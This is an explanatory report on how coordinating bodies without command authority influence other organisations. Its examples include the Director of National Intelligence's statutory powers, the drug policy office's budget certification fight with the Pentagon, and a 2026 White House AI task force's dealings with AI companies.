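# Coordinating bodies without operational authority: how they get results, how they are resisted, and how they compare with direct regulation of AI developers

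## What a coordinating body can and cannot do

A coordinating body is an office whose job is to align or improve the work of organisations it does not run. The best known in the United States is the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), a post Congress created in 2004, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, to head a community of spy agencies that mostly belong to other departments. The Office of National Drug Control Policy, part of the President's executive office, writes the strategy for the many federal agencies that deal with illegal drugs. The newest example is the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump announced in October 2026 to coordinate policy on artificial intelligence, which his administration officially calls "super intelligence".

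The people who run coordinating bodies lack most of an ordinary manager's powers. They try to change what other organisations do without giving orders, for example by publishing recommendations, influencing budgets or speaking to the President. How well this works depends partly on the law behind each method, and at least as much on who the other organisation answers to.

### Command, coordination, oversight and regulation

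Operational authority is the legal power to give binding orders about an organisation's daily work, staff and spending. The Secretary of Defense holds it over the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) also oversees the NSA, but the Pentagon, its host department, employs and commands its staff.

Coordination means getting separate organisations to work toward the same goals without commanding them. According to Finklea's *Office of National Drug Control Policy and Its Role in Federal Drug Control*, the office sets the priorities and objectives of the federal drug effort. The agents who make the arrests work for other organisations.

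Oversight means reviewing how others carry out a policy and reporting the findings. In 2010 Congress told its audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to look for federal programmes that duplicate one another. GAO found 34 areas of overlap and could publish them, but it had no power to close any of the programmes involved.

A direct regulator can set binding rules for outsiders, usually firms, demand information from them, and penalize violations or stop an activity. The US workplace safety agency, for instance, sets standards for employers and sends inspectors to enforce them.

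Official usage is looser than this. The Congressional Research Service's *Interagency Collaborative Arrangements and Activities* (2011) reserves "coordination" for arrangements in which a lead official can direct the other members, and calls an arrangement among equals "collaboration". It gives the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) as the most far-reaching example of coordination. Yet the Service's *Intelligence Reform After Five Years* (2010) describes the DNI's post as one that calls for sharing power and building consensus rather than for decisive direction. The verbs in a statute or charter, such as "may request", "must consult" and "shall approve", are therefore a better guide to a body's authority than the word "coordination".

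Jay Clayton is now both the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) and the chair of the AI task force. At his confirmation hearing in July 2026, MeriTalk reported, he told senators that the DNI's office should act like a board of directors and stay out of operations, because "it's difficult to be both operations and oversight". The comparison somewhat overstates the office's power, since a company's board can dismiss the chief executive but the DNI cannot dismiss the head of the NSA.

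### A scale of powers

One can rank levers by how hard each makes it for the other organisation to carry on as before. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) ranks the ways in which Congress makes one US agency listen to another, from the least burdensome to the most. Its examples fall in the middle of the broader scale of levers.

1. Ask for information. At its weakest this is a polite letter. At its strongest it is a legal right: under the U.S. Code's *Title 21*, the heads of agencies in the drug control programme must hand over, on request, statistics, studies and reports on their drug work and on how they spend the money.
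2. Be consulted. Under the pesticide law the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) "may consult" other agencies when it registers a product, which adds little, since nothing stopped it from doing so before. The Endangered Species Act makes consultation compulsory for any agency planning a major project that could harm a protected species.
3. Require a reasoned answer. This is a duty to respond, or comply-or-explain. Before it issues pesticide regulations, the EPA must ask the Secretaries of Agriculture and of Health for their opinions, and if they write back within thirty days it must publish their comments along with its reply. The law on hydropower licences is stiffer: the energy regulator may reject another agency's recommendation only if it finds a conflict with its own legal duties, and it must publish that finding.
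4. Require concurrence. The Interior Department cannot issue rules on the disposal of coal-mining waste until the EPA agrees. Concurrence is strong but clumsy. A power line across federal land may need approval from several agencies, and any one of them can stop it.
5. Block money. The body can refuse to let an agency shift funds, or declare formally that a budget request is too small for the shared strategy.
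6. Give orders. This is operational authority, and an office that holds it across the board has stopped being a coordinating body.

A body's formal powers can be a misleading guide to its influence. Consultation over endangered species is technically procedural, but Freeman and Rossi point out that an agency that disregards the wildlife agencies' advice risks civil and criminal penalties, and a court may strike down its decision. In practice, the wildlife agencies have something close to a veto. Conversely, a body with a right of approval that it never dares to use has much less influence than that right suggests.

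With that caution, six bodies that differ widely in their powers sit roughly as follows:

- The DNI reaches the fifth rung on money, because under the U.S. Code's *Title 50* agencies need the DNI's approval, or must follow the DNI's procedures, to move funds within the national intelligence budget ($76.5 billion in fiscal year 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024)). The DNI touches the sixth in directing what the agencies collect, but does not run them.
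- The US drug policy office also reaches the fifth rung. PolicyRisk's *Title 21*, a summary of the statute, puts the threshold for its approval at $5 million or 10 percent of a programme, and treats thirty days of silence as consent.
- The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, sits on the third. It can compel evidence by subpoena, and the Secretary of Transportation must answer its recommendations in writing, with reasons for any refusal. Airlines and manufacturers owe it no such answer.
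- The Financial Stability Board, through which the finance ministries, central banks and regulators of the major economies agree on common standards, sits between the first and the third. Its members submit to reviews by their peers, but its charter creates no legal obligations.
- The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US nuclear operators founded after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, has no legal powers at all. Its teams inspect and grade member plants, with a federal regulator in the background that can shut a plant down.
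- The White House AI task force sits on the first rung in its dealings with companies. At its launch the White House had given it no role in enforcing the voluntary safety pledge that six of them had signed, as El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* noted.

### Who settles a dispute

The scale leaves out what matters most for AI, which is whether somebody above the parties can settle their disagreements. When two agencies of one government disagree, somebody above both can decide, and the whole design depends on that person. If the drug policy office refuses to let an agency move funds, the head of the agency can appeal to the President. An order President Clinton signed on international drug policy sent disagreements among agencies first to the drug policy director for mediation, then to the Cabinet members concerned and, if necessary, to the President. The DNI likewise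 presents the national intelligence budget to the President together with any comments from the departments.

Few disputes can reach the President, who has little time for them. The two sides probably settle most of them earlier, based on how each expects the President to rule. A coordinator's power therefore depends largely on the President's support, and without it the coordinator can do little more than hold meetings. The Congressional Research Service observed in 2011 that White House "czars" with no statutory power over agencies could still have real power across them, so long as the President backed them.

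A private firm has no such superior, so if an AI company turns down a request from the task force, no official can simply order its chief executive to comply. The government needs a statute, a contract or a court, or else something the company wants or fears. Congress made this distinction between agencies and others in the drug policy statute. Under the U.S. Code, the director may "acquire data from agencies" but only "request data from any other entity".

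Clayton is both DNI and chair of the task force, so he deals with intelligence agencies and with companies. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 he and the task force's three vice chairs warned AI companies that late notification, inadequate corrective action and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". If a DNI sent that warning to an intelligence agency, it would be a threat to take the matter to the President, who can remove people. It is less clear what would happen to a company that gave late notification. Participants in that week's meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

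A duty to publish reasons for rejecting advice is weaker when it applies to companies than when it applies to agencies. An agency's published reasons become part of a record that a judge may later examine, and Freeman and Rossi see much of the value of such duties in that record. A company's reasons face no comparable review unless another law provides for one. Clayton has suggested finance as a model, El Cronista reported, because officials there developed their risk models jointly with the firms they supervise. But the bodies he named, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, are direct regulators with the power to punish the banks they were negotiating with.

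The distinction between agencies and firms is not absolute. Agencies also answer to Congress, whose committees control their money and guard their own jurisdictions, and some regulators are independent enough that a President cannot easily overrule them. The members of the Financial Stability Board come from sovereign states, so they have no common superior. INPO deals with private companies, but the regulator behind it and the operators' shared fear that one plant's accident will ruin them all partly substitute for a common superior. It is therefore useful to ask of any coordinating body who, if anyone, can settle a dispute that it is losing.

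### Why governments choose the design anyway

Governments usually set up coordinating bodies for speed. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, notes that crises and fast technological change have cut the time governments have to deliberate, while more of their priorities need several ministries to act at once. A President can create a coordinating body in days. Trump announced the AI task force on October 4, 2026, and it adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day clock (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). This is fast because it skips the legislature, but a body that needs statutory powers has to wait for a law. Two congressional committees called for a Director of National Intelligence in December 2002. The law passed two years later, and the office opened in April 2005.

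A coordinating body can also operate with a fairly small staff. In 2010 the DNI's office had about 1,600 officials, plus contractors, to oversee sixteen agencies. But the member agencies also supply staff, data and attention that they would otherwise use for their own work.

Judging by the intelligence case, a better reason is that expertise stays where people use it. In 2004 some in Congress wanted to move the big technical agencies, including the NSA and the office that runs spy satellites, out of the Pentagon and under the new director. Others replied that military commanders depend on those agencies during operations, and Congress left them in the Pentagon. Freeman and Rossi add that separate agencies can compete usefully and protect the government if any one of them fails.

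Another reason to use a coordinating body is to avoid a merger. The Department of Homeland Security absorbed functions from more than forty agencies after 2001, and Freeman and Rossi call its gains in efficiency and effectiveness highly debatable. Disputes over jurisdiction persisted, and GAO warned that overlapping drug investigations could put officers in danger. A merger often just moves such disputes inside a single agency. Mergers are also hard to get through Congress, where committees stand to lose their oversight of the agencies involved. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress left the securities and futures regulators separate despite proposals to combine them. Freeman and Rossi accept that some mergers make sense, so this is an argument about typical cases.

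The usual objection to this design is that it gives the coordinator responsibility without power. The first three Directors of National Intelligence each lasted less than two years, and the Congressional Research Service quotes a newspaper's description of the job as "lacking in authority, yet held to account for each undetected terrorist plot". In the same analysis, the Service expects anyone in the post to face regular criticism, either for meddling or for failing to use powers that the law leaves ambiguous. If the coordinator takes the blame while the host departments keep the power, those departments have less reason to fix the problem.

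Thomas Fingar and Mary Margaret Graham, who were among the DNI's first deputy directors and so are not neutral, argued in 2010 that analysts could not routinely collaborate until the office changed rules that kept people with the same clearances from seeing each other's data. If they are right, the office changed how the agencies worked without having command over them. Lack of command is therefore a more serious weakness in a body that must deliver results on its own than in one whose task is to remove obstacles between others.

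### What counts as an effect

A coordinating body is effective when organisations act differently because it exists. Meetings, strategies and signed pledges are not yet changes in conduct, and a real change might have happened without the body. For example, information flowed more freely among US intelligence agencies after 2005, but Congress had already removed legal barriers to sharing in October 2001, and Fingar and Graham themselves partly credited better technology.

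Officials coordinate informally all the time. Freeman and Rossi describe a group of career officials from several departments who had met over lunch for twenty-five years to trade expertise and work out common approaches. A new coordinating body has to improve on this kind of informal coordination, not just on having none.

On December 3, 2026, six AI companies agreed with the AI task force to hire external auditors for model safety by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The agreement changes nothing for a company that had already planned to hire an auditor that month, but it adds a year of outside scrutiny for one that would have waited a year, provided that the company gives the auditor access.

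## Writing the mandate: powers granted and clauses that weaken them

The wording of a coordinating body's founding text decides many of its later disputes. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which created the post of Director of National Intelligence, is a useful case because several people involved have described the bargaining. Congress wrote it in under five months during an election year, and most of the powers it grants come with limits that someone involved wanted.

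### What the 9/11 Commission asked for

Until 2005 the head of the CIA was also Director of Central Intelligence (DCI) and coordinated all the other spy agencies. *How to Do It?*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, argued that the DCI had three jobs: running the CIA, managing the other agencies and serving as the President's chief analyst. According to the chapter, no recent DCI had done all three well, and the management of the other agencies usually suffered.

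The commissioners also thought the DCI lacked the basic powers of a chief executive, above all control over money and senior appointments. The DCI combined the agencies' budget requests into one programme, but Congress gave the money for the three big technical agencies to the Secretary of Defense, who passed it on. These agencies were the NSA, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which works with imagery, and the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs the spy satellites. The Secretary had to seek the DCI's agreement on who should lead them, but could recommend a candidate to the President without it.

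The commissioners proposed a National Intelligence Director in the President's executive office, with a staff of several hundred. The director would receive a single appropriation for national intelligence, divide it among the agencies, move money when priorities changed and submit the nominations for the top jobs. The agencies would mostly stay in their departments and keep running operations. The commissioners modeled this on a very large company, where the chief executive controls money and senior appointments while the divisions do the work. They conceded that a director with no agency to run might have a weaker base of support.

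### How the House, the Senate and the Pentagon bargained

The Pentagon had the most to lose. Donald Rumsfeld, then Secretary of Defense, told the Commission that there might be ways to strengthen intelligence but that centralization was not one of them. But according to Van Hook, a historian on the DNI's staff, the directors of the NSA and the NGA saw merit in moving their agencies under the new director. In *Intelligence Reform* (Hadley, Allen and McLaughlin, 2024), McLaughlin recalls that when he was acting DCI, he, Michael Hayden of the NSA and James Clapper of the NGA proposed putting their three agencies under a DNI with full authority over budgets and staff, because they thought a weak director would be the worst outcome. The White House never acknowledged the proposal.

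President Bush endorsed creating a national intelligence director on August 2, 2004, but said the director would "oversee and coordinate". Senate leaders gave the job of writing the bill to the Governmental Affairs Committee, bypassing the intelligence and armed services committees, which they expected to clash. The committee's leaders, Susan Collins and Joseph Lieberman, wrote a bill that gave the director full authority over the national intelligence budget but left the three technical agencies in the Pentagon's chain of command. The Senate passed it in October by 96 to 2.

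Two days later the House passed a rival bill, by 282 to 134, that gave the Pentagon more power over its agencies. Duncan Hunter, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, feared that a strong director would endanger intelligence support for troops in combat. At his request, General Richard Myers, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote a letter supporting a House provision that placed the Secretary of Defense between the new director and the technical agencies. Hunter published the letter during the negotiations, which made the House side less willing to compromise.

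The White House preferred the Senate's stronger budget powers to the House's, but it also wanted a "preservation of authorities" clause, which the Senate had left out. The clause was meant to protect the chain of command from cabinet secretaries to the intelligence agencies in their departments. The administration that was creating the post was therefore also the source of the clause that later gave the DNI so much trouble.

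The Senate wanted no cap on moving money between agencies, while the House wanted a cap of 5 percent of an agency's budget. In November the Senate's negotiators accepted 10 percent, but the final law has both a 5 percent cap and a dollar limit. The preservation clause was the last obstacle. Over the first weekend of December, negotiators and White House staff searched a thesaurus for wording that would protect the departments without crippling the director. They settled on "does not abrogate", and aides cleared the phrase with Lieberman.

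In 2008 Senator Jay Rockefeller, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the negotiators had left some issues ambiguous or unresolved rather than let the talks collapse. The law probably could not have passed otherwise, but the ambiguity favoured agencies that wanted to carry on as before over the new office, which needed clear rules to make changes.

### The DNI's powers, one at a time

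Section 3024 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Responsibilities and authorities of the Director of National Intelligence*, sets out most of the powers that came from this bargain.

The DNI gives the departments guidance on the national intelligence budget, receives their proposals and must then "develop and determine" a single budget for the President's approval. The DCI could only "facilitate" one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Director of National Intelligence Statutory Authorities*. The White House Office of Management and Budget releases the money at the DNI's "exclusive direction", and the Service concludes that a DNI could withhold funds from an agency that ignored the DNI's spending priorities. But the host departments' comptrollers still pay out the money. If a comptroller defies the DNI's direction, the DNI must report this to the President and Congress within fifteen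 days. The DNI only "participates" in developing the separate military intelligence budget, for which the administration requested $33.6 billion for fiscal year 2026.

Hadley and colleagues are much less impressed by the budget powers. They think the DNI had real budgetary authority only over the DNI's own office, and could otherwise only consult, recommend and advocate. Hadley and Allen both saw how the act worked while serving in the Bush White House. The two views are probably compatible, because a DNI who cut off the NSA's money would damage the intelligence that the President expects the DNI to deliver, and would have to defend the decision against the Secretary of Defense.

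Moving money is a narrower power than blocking the agencies' own transfers. When the DNI wants to take money from one programme for another, the statute sets a string of conditions:

- The White House budget office must approve, and the DNI must first consult the heads of the affected departments.
- The money must go to a higher-priority activity, and the move must meet an emergent need, make a programme more effective or save money.
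- It cannot go into the contingency reserves of the DNI or the CIA.
- It cannot terminate an acquisition programme.
- The total taken from a department in one fiscal year must be less than $150 million and also less than 5 percent of the department's national intelligence funds.

The last two conditions apply unless the department head or the head's deputy concurs. Without that concurrence, the yearly limit is 5 percent of the department's funds or $150 million, whichever is smaller. The percentage is the smaller limit for departments with less than $3 billion in funds.

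| Department's national intelligence funds | 5 percent of those funds | Limit on what the DNI can take in a year without concurrence | Limit as a share of the funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $100 million | $100 million | 5 percent |
| $3 billion | $150 million | $150 million | 5 percent |
| $20 billion | $1 billion | $150 million | 0.75 percent |

A department with ten times as much money can thus lose only one and a half times as much. The limit protects the Pentagon best, and most of the money is there. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that the Secretary of Defense controlled 85 percent of intelligence spending before the act. Because the limit applies to money taken out of a "department or agency, as appropriate", lawyers could also argue over whether the Pentagon's agencies share one limit or each have their own.

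The dollar cap has also shrunk relative to the national programme, because Congress has not raised it as the programme has grown. The programme cost $47.5 billion in fiscal year 2008, according to Neary (2010), in *Intelligence Reform, 2001–2009*. The administration requested $81.9 billion for 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Director of National Intelligence (DNI)* (2025). As a share of the programme, $150 million is now about 40 percent smaller than it was in 2008.

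Even a transfer within the cap can be slow. Before 2004, Van Hook writes, moving intelligence money took many months and the attention of several congressional committees, so DCIs did it less often than they might have. The 2004 act kept the existing procedures for notifying those committees, but it improved on the old law, which let the DCI move money only if the affected agencies did not object. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) restated that national intelligence funds may be moved only as this part of the statute allows.

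This section of the statute no longer gives the DNI power to move staff. The 2004 act let the DNI, with the budget office's approval, transfer people between agencies for up to two years, and send up to 100 people to a new intelligence centre in its first twelve months. The DNI had to work out the procedures for the two-year transfers with the departments. In December 2025 the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) removed the whole subsection, along with the DNI's statutory power to create new centres. The DNI can still set personnel policies for all the agencies, and since 2023 the statute has called those policies "binding".

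The statute uses its strongest verbs for the DNI's power over tasking, or deciding what the agencies collect and analyse. The DNI is to "manage and direct" tasking, approve requests for collection and resolve conflicts when two customers want the same satellite. The President can override this, and the Secretary of Defense can take over tasking under arrangements agreed with the DNI. Agencies outside the national programme receive only "advisory tasking".

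Strong verbs in the mandate did not by themselves enable the DNI to direct collection. Neary, who had worked in the DNI's office, described the coordination centre it set up for that purpose as it stood around 2009. Its staff gathered data from the agencies by hand, relied on the large ones to comply voluntarily, and had no immediate way to issue an order. By 2024 McLaughlin, who had begun as a sceptic, thought the DNI played an essential role in tasking.

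Under the statute, the DNI "shall have access to all national intelligence" that any federal body collects, unless the President directs otherwise, and subject to other laws and to guidelines agreed with the Attorney General. But the DNI's access does not give a CIA analyst the right to read the NSA's files. Neary gives the example of a shared library that held over 1.8 million intelligence products, with contributions from nearly every agency. It worked partly because it was only a catalogue, and the agencies still decided who could read the items in it.

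The Commission had also wanted the director to control senior appointments, but the DNI got only part of that power. A department head cannot fill the top job at the NSA, the NGA or the NRO, or recommend a nominee to the President, unless the DNI concurs. On dismissals, the DNI is limited to consultation and recommendations.

### The preservation clause

Section 1018 of the act requires the President to issue guidelines for using the DNI's powers in a way that "respects and does not abrogate the statutory responsibilities of the heads of the departments". It then lists some of the protected laws, including the general statutes under which the secretaries run their departments. The clause could do so much damage because a secretary's general authority covers everything the department does, so almost any common policy on staff or computer systems touches it. Such a policy rarely abrogates a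 responsibility, which would mean abolishing it, but the clause named nobody to decide whether a given policy had done so.

Neary describes how agencies used the gap. An agency that disliked a DNI initiative would assert that it impinged on the prerogatives of the agency's secretary and decline to take part. While lawyers at the agencies and departments reviewed the matter, the agency carried on as before, so it did not need to win the legal argument. Agencies did not use this tactic against initiatives connected to the national intelligence budget, presumably because the DNI's powers there were explicit. The Defense and Justice departments resisted most.

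The guidelines might have settled the question, but by the end of 2011 no President had issued any. The Congressional Research Service reports that some observers thought DNIs had not pushed hard enough for the departments to demand guidelines, while others thought guidelines might weaken the DNI further.

Bush repaired part of the damage in July 2008, more than three years after the DNI's office opened, by revising *Executive Order 12333* (1981), the basic presidential order on intelligence. Under the revised text, the agencies "shall" implement the DNI's directives, and a department head who believes a directive violates section 1018 must take the matter to the DNI, the National Security Council or the President. In Neary's reading, this made cabinet secretaries the only people who could raise the objection. An agency's lawyers could no longer hold up a policy without persuading a secretary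 to spend time and influence on it, and few secretaries would take a dispute over training standards to the President.

The revision has its own weaknesses. It sets no deadline for an objection, and it is unclear whether an agency must comply while the dispute is pending. It also widened the responsibilities that departments could defend, although fewer people could object on their behalf. Section 1018 protects the "statutory responsibilities" of department heads, while the order protects their "statutory or other responsibilities" and extends the protection to the Director of the CIA.

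### The CIA lawyers' argument

The CIA could not use section 1018 in the first years, because it belongs to no department and has no secretary whose responsibilities a DNI could abrogate. Some of its lawyers argued instead that the agency did not work for the DNI at all, since the DNI lacked the day-to-day operational oversight that a cabinet secretary has over a department. Neary recalls that CIA staff would come up to him after his talks and privately correct him for suggesting that the agency worked for the DNI.

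The argument drew on the CIA's history. The National Security Act of 1947 placed the agency "under the National Security Council", which made it independent of every department. By 2004 Congress had cut that phrase, and the law stated only that "there is a Central Intelligence Agency". The 2004 act made the DNI head of the intelligence community and provided that the CIA's director "shall report to" the DNI about the agency's activities.

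Neary thinks the lawyers were wrong, and the evidence mostly supports him. The debate in Congress suggests that the CIA was meant to be subordinate to the DNI. The statute also has the DNI ensure the CIA's compliance with the law directly, but the DNI must go through host departments for the other agencies. When McConnell, the second DNI, complained in 2007 that he had no line authority over the agencies, he made an exception for the CIA.

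Still, the wording gave the lawyers some basis for their position, because to "report to" someone can mean to take orders from that person or merely to keep them informed. The settlement was more explicit about the NSA, the NGA and the NRO, which it left under the "authority, direction, and control" of the Secretary of Defense. Congress did not use that phrase for the DNI and the CIA. The Congressional Research Service, which has no stake in the matter, wrote that the DNI "will not oversee the CIA" but that the CIA's director would report to the DNI. Leon Panetta, nominated to run the agency, gave several evasive answers at his confirmation hearing in February 2009 before he told a persistent senator that "the DNI is my boss".

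### More law, or better use of the law

From 2007, the DNIs and Congress argued over whether the post needed stronger powers. That April, McConnell told federal officials that he lacked the authority to lead the agencies, and the administration asked Congress for more. The Senate Intelligence Committee approved several new powers, including the right to review serious failures inside an agency. The House committee approved far fewer and was disappointed that the DNI "has not assumed a more directive role" with existing powers. McConnell partly agreed, accepting that the act had strengthened the DNI's position and that the community's leaders had not fully explained the new powers in guidance to the agencies.

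Neary proposed the most sweeping legislation. He wanted Congress to move the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the NSA, the NGA and the NRO directly under the DNI. The Secretary of Defense would concur in the choice of leaders for the former Pentagon agencies, reversing the existing roles. But Neary also blamed the first two DNIs for never clearly explaining what their office was for. The staff they inherited had supported the old DCI, who coordinated agencies that chose to cooperate.

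Clapper held both views at different times. In 2004 he helped propose a DNI with full authority. As the nominee for the post in 2010, he told senators he planned no dramatic change. Once in office, he did try to separate the national intelligence budget from the Pentagon's, but dropped the plan after members of the House expressed concern.

Hadley and colleagues expect any new attempt to legislate stronger powers for the DNI to meet the same resistance that defeated such powers in 2004, and to fail unless a major crisis comes first. They think the President should instead visibly embrace the DNI's role and make clear that the DNI's recommendations on money and personnel will carry great weight.

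Whether a DNI needs new law or better use of existing powers depends on the obstacle. Much of the trouble with Section 1018 came from how agencies used it, and Bush eased that with an order, so the advocates of better use were right about that clause. But a DNI cannot raise the transfer cap by being more assertive, and only Congress could have moved the NSA out of the Pentagon. An institution's design also can't rely entirely on a President's backing, because the next President may not offer it. Congress has never given a DNI full control of budgets, so how much more that would have achieved is unknown.

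Congress strengthened the statute gradually. In 2010 it added the power to review failures, and in 2022 it changed a duty to "encourage" sound analytic methods into a duty to "require" them. The repeals of December 2025 weakened the statute. They followed a plan to cut the DNI's staff by more than 40 percent, and an acting director, Bill Pulte, made further cuts before the Senate confirmed Jay Clayton in July 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Senate confirms Clayton as Trump’s next intelligence director*).

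At Clayton's hearing, according to MeriTalk, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand pressed him to restore three intelligence centres that the office had absorbed in 2025, and he promised only an assessment. The Cipher Brief's *DNI Day Two* proposes keeping the post but returning most operational functions to the agencies after a 90-day review. It also questions whether the office has the right authorities to lead the intelligence community. An office can therefore be both smaller and stronger. The 9/11 Commission wanted one with a few hundred people and control over the budget.

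### Statute or executive order

On August 27, 2004, five weeks after the 9/11 Commission reported, President Bush signed an order that strengthened the Director of Central Intelligence (DCI). The order added to the DCI's functions under existing law but had no means of enforcement. Officials told reporters that the President had gone as far as he could without legislation. Less than four months later, the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act abolished the DCI's post.

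President Bush created a National Counterterrorism Center by executive order in 2004, and Congress then wrote the centre into that year's intelligence reform act. This left two founding texts, which the Congressional Research Service thought might conflict. The act also made the centre's director answer to the Director of National Intelligence on intelligence and to the President on planning joint counterterrorism operations. A later commission on intelligence failures worried about this arrangement.

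Homeland security took a similar path. In October 2001, Bush appointed Tom Ridge as the first assistant to the President for homeland security and created a Homeland Security Council. The appointment gave the country a coordinator within weeks of the attacks. In November 2002 he signed the act creating the Department of Homeland Security, which brought border and transport security under one secretary. The council remained, and in 2004 the 9/11 Commission found it working in parallel with the National Security Council and recommended merging the two.

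A statutory power does not always outlast an executive order, although the usual advice is to put anything that must last into a statute because a new President can revoke an order with a signature. Executive Order 12333 dates from 1981, and Presidents amended it in 2003, 2004 and 2008 rather than start again. The DNI's statutory power to transfer staff lasted 21 years before Congress ended it in a bill that also covered defence, energy and the Coast Guard. A more reliable advantage of a statute is that it can change other statutes, which an order cannot do. Government Executive's *Intelligence File Set in Stone* (2008) explained that the revised order was not a law but gave the President a chance to say how the agencies should carry one out. Bush could therefore decide who might invoke section 1018, but he could not repeal it.

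The December 2025 repeal illustrates this distinction. It removed the words in section 3024 that let the DNI establish intelligence centres, but the 2008 text of the order still allows it. A DNI who relied on the order to create one would face a fair question about whether Congress had meant to forbid it.

### A drafting checklist

Someone who is writing a mandate for a coordinating body can test the draft against these points.

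1. Define the reporting line. If the body is to command a member organisation, write "authority, direction and control". If it is not, write that too, and state what the member must report and when.
2. For each power, ask what happens if the other side does nothing. Where the body needs someone's concurrence, set a date after which silence counts as consent.
3. If a preservation clause is unavoidable, let only the head of a department invoke it, in person and in writing. Name the official who will decide, give that official a deadline, and keep the directive in force until then.
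4. Do not let a clause depend on guidelines that nobody has to write. Set a date for them and provide a default rule in case they never appear.
5. Work every numerical limit through for the smallest and the largest member. Use percentages, or index dollar amounts to the budget, and state whether a department and its agencies share one allowance.
6. Trace the money to the person who releases it. If that person works for a host department, require a report of any refusal, addressed to somebody who can act on it.
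7. Look for members that do not fit the general scheme, as the CIA did not, and test each clause on them separately.
8. Use a statute for anything that must override another statute, and an order for procedures that will need frequent repair. If a statute replaces an earlier order, revoke the order or state which one prevails.
9. Give the draft to a lawyer from the most reluctant member and ask for the best argument for refusing to comply. Then rewrite the sentence on which the argument relies.

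## Moving agencies through budgets, staffing and the chief executive

A coordinator who cannot give orders can still influence an agency through a formal role in something the agency has to do anyway, such as requesting money, publishing rules, filling jobs or occasionally explaining itself to the head of government. With such a role, the coordinator can delay or embarrass the agency, or change its mind. Published recommendations lack this advantage because an agency can usually ignore them and carry on with its work.

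### Certifying a budget

Since 1988, Congress has required the US drug policy office to decide each year whether other agencies plan to spend enough on drug control, a process called certification. GAO's *Drug Control* (1999) covers one full cycle, for the fiscal year that began in October 1998.

The cycle starts with the office's annual strategy. By July 1 the office must tell departments which drug programmes it wants them to fund. Programme managers, agency heads and department heads must then send the office their drug budget requests when they send them to their own superiors, and before the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sees them. The office's director either certifies in writing that a request is adequate or refuses, and a refusal must name a programme or a sum that would make the request adequate. Under the 1988 act, the department head then had to comply before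 sending the budget to OMB.

Seeing departments' budget figures early is probably more useful to the US Office of National Drug Control Policy than certifying them. In August 1997 the office wrote to departments listing the programmes that needed more money. Its director, Barry McCaffrey, used the letters as agendas for meetings with cabinet secretaries while they could still change their plans.

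"Adequate" is a loose standard. The office's analysts checked whether a budget matched the strategy, covered the listed programmes and contained enough money, and internal memos described the result as a collective opinion, not a technical analysis. An agency can fail the test by asking for too little, but hardly by asking for too much. That year the office issued fourteen decisions, covering about 93 percent of the proposed drug budget. Thirteen were approvals, including three for agencies that had not yet submitted a complete budget.

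The fourteenth went to the Pentagon, which had received $848 million for drug control in fiscal year 1998 and planned to ask for $809 million for 1999. In September McCaffrey asked it to add $141 million: $75 million to reduce coca growing in the Andes, $30 million for the National Guard, $24 million for Mexico and $12 million for the Caribbean. On November 6 he refused to certify the budget, a step that Government Executive's *DoD, Drug Czar in Budget Spat* (1997) called unprecedented.

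Defense Secretary William Cohen replied the same day that the sums were excessive. The Pentagon already planned to spend $12 million in Mexico and would find it hard to spend more. It also needed new authority from Congress for the work in the Andes. Defense officials complained that the demand would squeeze other military programmes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Drug Czar Attacks Pentagon's Effort in Fight*.

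The duty to comply did not settle the matter, so McCaffrey wrote to senior officials in the administration and in Congress, then appealed to OMB for the whole $141 million. In mid-December the Pentagon announced it would support more money, and by the end of the month it had agreed with OMB on $883 million. That gave McCaffrey $74 million, just over half of what he had requested. The Pentagon also agreed to put $15 million of expected savings toward the National Guard work.

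The Pentagon's result looks better when compared with those of the three other agencies GAO studied: the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the Customs Service, and the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), which pays for drug treatment.

| Agency (fiscal year 1999, $ millions) | First request | Amount certified | President's request | Enacted by Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
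| DEA | 1,390 | 1,309 | 1,255 | 1,299 |
| Customs | 844 | 773 | 673 | 956 |
| SAMHSA | 1,649 | 1,630 | 1,360 | 1,481 |
| Pentagon | 809 | refused | 883 | 937 |

OMB cut all three certified budgets. In SAMHSA's case, the parent department had first cut the agency's request to about $1.44 billion, and the drug office drafted a letter rejecting it and calling for at least $450 million more. After two meetings, the department took the unusual step of sending OMB an amended budget that added about $192 million, and the office certified it a week later. OMB kept the extra treatment money but cut other parts of the agency's drug budget, so the President's request ended up $270 million below the certified amount.

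GAO concluded that certification had raised the proposed budget of only one of the four agencies, the Pentagon. This is probably because a refusal to certify creates a dispute that OMB and the President have to settle, while nobody has to act on a certificate. The evidence covers only one year and four agencies, though, and the Pentagon could afford to give way because $141 million was less than a tenth of 1 percent of its total budget.

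Congress later brought the Pentagon's anti-drug funding to $937 million, close to the $950 million McCaffrey had wanted. The office can't be credited with all of that, because much of the extra drug funding that year came from an emergency spending law and a companion act. McCaffrey had opposed the act as an attempt by Congress to micromanage drug strategy.

The legal provisions behind the office had lapsed on September 30, 1997, five weeks before the refusal. Congress kept funding the office but did not renew the provisions until October 1998. GAO's account of the Pentagon's replies contains no objection based on the lapse, and both sides apparently treated the procedure as a working part of the budget season anyway.

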